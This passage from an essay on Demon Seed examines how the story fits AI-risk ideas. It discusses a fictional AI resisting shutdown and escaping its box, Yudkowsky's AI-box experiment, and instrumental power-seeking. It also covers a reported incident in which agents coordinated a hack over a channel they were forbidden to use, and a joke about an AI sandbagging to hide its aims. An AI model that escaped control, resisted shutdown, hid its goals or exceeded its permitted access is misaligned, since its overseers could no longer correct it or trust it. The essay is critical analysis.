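Accounts differ on what happens to the child. TV Tropes says Susan kills it, while *Analysis of 'Demon Seed'* says Proteus hopes the child will kill Susan. Both accounts can be true if Proteus did not see the end of the fight, as its questions to Harris suggest. After some three hundred pages of devotion to Susan, the woman it loves, Proteus asks him, "Is she dead?" and then says, "Tell me that she's dead."

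In the epilogue, Proteus is calm again. It admits to some faults, offers to correct them through therapy, and says it is content to stay in its box until new opportunities arise. People are deciding what to do with it, and it doubts that they would be so unreasonable as to switch it off for good. The text stops there. So many readers thought pages were missing that Koontz wrote a one-page letter for booksellers, which, according to Collecting Koontz, explained the ending and confirmed that the text was complete. The obvious reading is that somebody switched Proteus off while it was still talking. The ending works well because Proteus narrates the whole book and so cannot report the verdict.

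Koontz later brought Proteus back in a short sequel, "Friend of Man and Woman", named for the way Proteus likes to see itself. Collecting Koontz's *Friend of Man and Woman* lists an audiobook from April 2022 and a printed edition from that June, both of which include the 1997 novel. In the sequel, set several years later, a computer enthusiast turns Proteus back on. Proteus calls this its resurrection and terrorises him. TV Tropes takes the end of the 1997 novel as proof that people were smart enough not to risk letting Proteus loose again, but they evidently kept the machine after switching it off.

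## How the story is cited as a warning about AI, and how well it fits

Most people who cite *Demon Seed* as a warning are thinking of the house. On The Next Reel, Andy Nelson compares Alfred to Siri and Alexa, and the false Susan on the door screen to deepfakes. His co-host Pete Wright, who can lock his front door by voice, says he still wants the Harris house despite what happens to Susan in it. He would have left out the polyhedron because he found a house that turns on its owner frightening enough.

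In 2008, Pynadath jokingly recommended Harris's house to evil AIs looking for property, especially for its "assistive technology", which gives a computer useful hands and "a wholesome cover story for any nosy overseers". The cover story is plausible, since Joshua looks like something a hospital might buy.

The roboticist Robin Murphy, who writes the site Robotics Through Science Fiction, places the 1973 novel in a longer history of fictional automated homes. E. M. Forster imagined one in "The Machine Stops" (1909) and worried that people would grow weak by depending on it. Philip K. Dick joked in *Ubik* about a door that charges its owner to open. Koontz added a house that traps its occupant. Murphy doubts that this will happen in real life, partly because people are hardly ever at home, though that was truer in 2018, when she was writing, than it is now. In *Smart houses and domotics* (2018),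 a note on the same site, she writes that the benefits of such houses almost certainly outweigh the fears.

Her history of real products suggests a better reason for doubt. In 1963 Honeywell tried to sell a centrally controlled kitchen containing only Honeywell appliances, but few people wanted one. By 2018 the market had moved to a mixture of central and distributed control, often through assistants such as Alexa. Proteus has to take over only one computer because Harris designed the whole house around it. A house full of mismatched gadgets would be harder to seize in one night, although a shared assistant would bring back some of that weakness.

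Critics disagree about how much foresight the film showed. Den of Geek's *The Origins of Early Creepy Computer Movies* says viewers could read it as a metaphor for computer viruses and troll bots, but calls this a stretch for "a mostly silly picture". Observational Epidemiology's *I'm sure someone at the studio at some point described this project* (2026) finds the film very close to current stories about AI, but notes that its main elements were at least a decade old in 1977. *Star Trek* had already featured several rogue AIs and a plot that depended on faked footage. The film may seem modern mainly because people still imagine AI much as they did in the 1960s.

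Students at Emory University have also written about the film for a course. Ni (2024), in *How to deal with Evil AI*, uses it to ask how people can keep control of AI and what they could do after losing it. Another student post, *Demon Seed (1977) & Restrictions on Machine Learning in AI*, treats Proteus's control of the house as a forecast of unregulated machine learning and faults a 1996 American law governing internet companies. That law mostly concerns liability for what users post, so repealing it would probably do little to prevent a case like Susan's.

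AI safety researchers have hardly used the story. The clearest mention in a research paper is an entry in the list of 824 works behind *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025), which compared the choices of language models with those of fictional machines. The list includes the film but neither novel, and is broad enough to include the sitcom *Bob's Burgers*. A language model named the works and recalled the decisions in them, so nobody needed to watch the film to include it.

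Other writers on AI risk cite different films. AISafety.info, a website for newcomers to the subject, discusses *The Terminator*, *2001* and *Ex Machina*. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019) takes its film examples from *The Terminator*, *Colossus*, *I, Robot* and *Her*. *Demon Seed* is less famous than most of these, and a story about rape is awkward to bring up in a lecture on computer security.

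### Asking to leave the box

The word "box" is the link that AI safety readers are most likely to notice. Proteus asked Harris to let it out of one, and twenty-five years later the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky announced the AI-box experiment. In *AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky (2002) answered people who thought a superintelligence would be safe on sealed hardware if it could communicate only with its programmers. He replied that "Humans are not secure", so the superintelligence would talk them into releasing it.

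To test this, Yudkowsky played the AI and a sceptic played the gatekeeper in a private online chat of at least two hours. Yudkowsky agreed to pay the gatekeeper if he did not let the AI out. He offered Nathan Russell $10 in March 2002 and David McFadzean $20 that July. According to *AI in a box*, a forum discussion, both men let him out. Nobody else knows how he persuaded them, because the players agreed to keep the conversations secret. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

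After the second test, Yudkowsky wrote down a set of rules. The AI wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily decides to release it. It does not win by tricking him into typing "You are out" or by getting him to accept a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape. The gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or none, but he has to keep talking. The rules also give him sole power to release the AI, although Yudkowsky grants that a real AI might get out through lax security, for instance by persuading a night janitor with a cellphone.

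By these rules, the Harris of the film wins easily. Proteus asks once to be let out, Harris laughs, and the conversation is over. Proteus then escapes through the terminal in Harris's basement, a kind of exit Yudkowsky excluded. However firmly Harris refused, Proteus could still have used the terminal. The film is therefore a poor illustration of Yudkowsky's claim about persuasion but a good one of the problem he set aside. Nelson compares Harris's laughter with the confidence of Dr Forbin, the inventor in *Colossus*, who is equally sure that people will always be superior to the machine. Harris might have been more careful about terminals if he had taken the request seriously.

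The 1997 novel comes much closer to the experiment, with a confined machine, one listener and a very long plea. But one of Yudkowsky's rules makes the gatekeeper's job harder than Harris's. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer before he will release the AI, the AI can announce that it has supplied one, and he has to accept that it works. Harris could insist on seeing the dandruff cure first. The experiment tested whether talk alone could get the AI released, so we can learn little from it about a gatekeeper who can ask for proof and check it.

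The film's last scene is a similar test. Although Proteus never argued its way out of anything, two people who could still refuse it seem to give it what it wants because of the child's face.

None of this shows that the story influenced Yudkowsky. He mentions neither the film nor the novels in his announcement or his rules, and "box" is an obvious word for a place to keep something.

### A goal that nobody gave it

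Many warnings about AI are about badly worded requests. AISafety.info traces them to King Midas and the Sorcerer's Apprentice, who get what they literally asked for. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, an AI built to make paperclips, could turn everything, including people, into more of them. Sermanet and colleagues include this example in their questions. Colossus has a similar fault. Its makers ask it to prevent war, and The Dissolve describes it as unable to tell the spirit of its mission from the letter.

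Proteus does not misread its instructions. Nobody asked it for a child, and it understands exactly what its owners want from the ocean floor but refuses to help. This makes the story relevant to a current debate about language models. AISafety.info notes that some people expect these models to misread fewer wishes, because they appear to understand what humans intend, while others dispute this. Even if the optimists are right, the danger Proteus illustrates would remain, because an AI can understand an instruction perfectly and still want something else.

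The story is much weaker at explaining where the unwanted goal comes from. The film attributes it to a partly organic processor and all of human knowledge, and the 1997 Proteus says that needs and emotions inevitably follow from consciousness. Neither explanation would help an engineer much. Ni questions the goal itself, asking why an AI would choose to reproduce, which seems a human idea. The film partly answers this, because Proteus wants a body that people will hesitate to destroy, such as a child's. But Proteus's wish to feel the sun is just as human, and nothing in the plot explains it.

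The instrumental goals are more convincing. AISafety.info describes taking power and avoiding shutdown as instrumentally convergent, meaning that they help with so many final goals that very different AIs could pursue them. One way to apply this to the film is to imagine Proteus with a different final goal and see how much of the plot would still happen.

If Proteus wanted only to stop the mining, it would still need a terminal, because Harris controls the laboratory. It would still have reason to reassure Susan in Alfred's voice, since she might call someone to disconnect it. It might also lock her in once she noticed, send Gabler away with a false image, and kill him when he was about to fetch Harris. But it would have no reason to rape Susan, because it would not need to make her pregnant.

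Shutdown works differently in the film than in the usual examples. AISafety.info cites Skynet, the military AI in *The Terminator*, which fights back when people try to disable it. Proteus IV also switches itself back on early in the film, but by the end it no longer resists shutdown because the child is alive. The owners' safeguard may have worked exactly as they intended, but about a month too late, since switching off a machine can't undo what it has already done.

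### The machine as a controlling man

Some critics treat Proteus as a portrait of a man, and they draw their evidence partly from real homes. Hall (2018), in *Beware the Smart Home*, begins with Proteus's answer when Harris begs it to stop: "I am reason. It is the single emotion you permitted me, doctor." She remarks that it sounds like most of the men she met at university. She then turns from rogue AI to the question of who installs the devices in a home and who controls the passwords.

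Hall cites a *New York Times* investigation into domestic abuse through internet-connected locks, lights and cameras. Abusers, including former partners, used phone apps to watch and listen to women, turn off their air conditioning or change the code on the door. Proteus does much the same to Susan, so in this respect the story had come true by 2018, without any superintelligence. Hall extends the point to landlords who can reset a tenant's lock and employers who track cleaners through an app.

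The film offers more support for her argument than she mentions. Susan keeps the house after the separation, but her husband designed its systems and left his terminal in the basement. When he wants the terminal closed, he phones a colleague, so Susan's safety depends on an arrangement between two men at his workplace. In the 1997 novel, Susan is a computer expert who named Alfred herself, and she still loses control of her home. This complicates the argument, because knowing how the equipment works evidently isn't enough if somebody else can get into it.

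*Analysis of 'Demon Seed'* argues that Proteus has all the traits of a predatory man without needing a male body, and that it learned exploitation from owners who treat it purely as a servant. Real software can also learn contempt from people. Den of Geek gives the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within 24 hours because it had begun to post racist and misogynist abuse. Microsoft blamed the users who had taught it, much as the 1997 Proteus blames its makers. But Tay only posted remarks, and repeating abuse is very different from planning a kidnapping.

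It is less clear whether the film criticises such men or indulges them. *Julie Christie bears the Demon Seed* says the film takes Proteus's side, while the 1997 novel presents him without illusions. The reviewer compares Susan's last attempt to destroy the child to an abortion after a sexual assault, and objects that the film instead compensates her for her ordeal with a copy of her daughter. Thompson (2016), in *Why Demon Seed is the perfect companion piece to Black Mirror*, finds Proteus's wish to live easy to sympathise with and the rape scenes tastefully handled, but thinks the scenes could be accused of playing to male fantasies of degrading women.

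The shower scene is good evidence for that accusation. A University of Southern California page, *Demon Seed (1977)*, points out that the scene adds nothing to the plot and invites the audience to share the computer's voyeurism through the house cameras. It is hard for the film to condemn a man for spying on a woman when it offers the same view as entertainment.

Caroline McKenzie sees Proteus differently in her essay for Reverse Shot. She follows the colour blue from the computer's lasers and camera lenses to Susan's eyes and clothes and Amy's dress, and concludes that the film associates Proteus with the emotional female characters. She also notes that the men keep breaking their glasses. Her observations are careful, but they weaken the reading of Proteus as a controlling man less than they might seem to, because men who imprison their partners are usually emotional too.

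### Does the warning need a villain?

If Proteus behaves so much like a man, it may be a poor warning about machines. McKenzie comes close to this objection when she asks whether we should fear that computers become capable of atrocities only once they are thoroughly human. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) makes a related complaint about films in general and notes that serious writers on AI risk emphasise indifferent machines more than hostile ones. AISafety.info reports that many in the field dislike *The Terminator* as an example because audiences see Skynet as malicious when it could just be amoral.

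The reply is that Proteus's instrumental steps do not require lust or malice. A machine with no feelings about Gabler could still have killed him to keep him quiet. Harris's team likewise gave laboratory apes leukemia so that Proteus could find a treatment, presumably without hating the apes. McKenzie herself asks why a computer that regarded people as a lesser form of life should not treat them in the same way.

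This reply works well for the film, less well for the 1997 novel and hardly at all for the second half of the 1973 novel. Proteus could have a child without making Susan perform for it every night or listen while Shenk murders Arling. Those scenes depend on desire or cruelty. The reply also weakens the case for using this story, because if the useful warning is about access, concealment and shutdown, a teacher could get most of it from a story in which nobody is raped.

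A 2026 incident helps show which parts of Proteus resemble real systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents coordinated a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, on a message board they were not supposed to have. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that there were roughly 700 agents and that they were meant to be isolated from one another. They communicated to pursue goals they could not have achieved individually, so contact with each other was an instrumental goal, as the terminal is for Proteus. An agent can have such a goal without being malicious. The message board is also closer to Harris's forgotten terminal than to a gatekeeper who changes his mind.

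Proteus hides what it is doing to Susan, but it refuses the mining work openly, so its owners know that it objects. In that way it is easier to deal with than a machine that hides everything. Pynadath jokes that Proteus's noble stand was a design flaw, and that "a more pragmatic evil AI" would have done the minimum its contract required and spent the rest of its time on world domination. The owners of such an AI might notice nothing worse than mediocre work.
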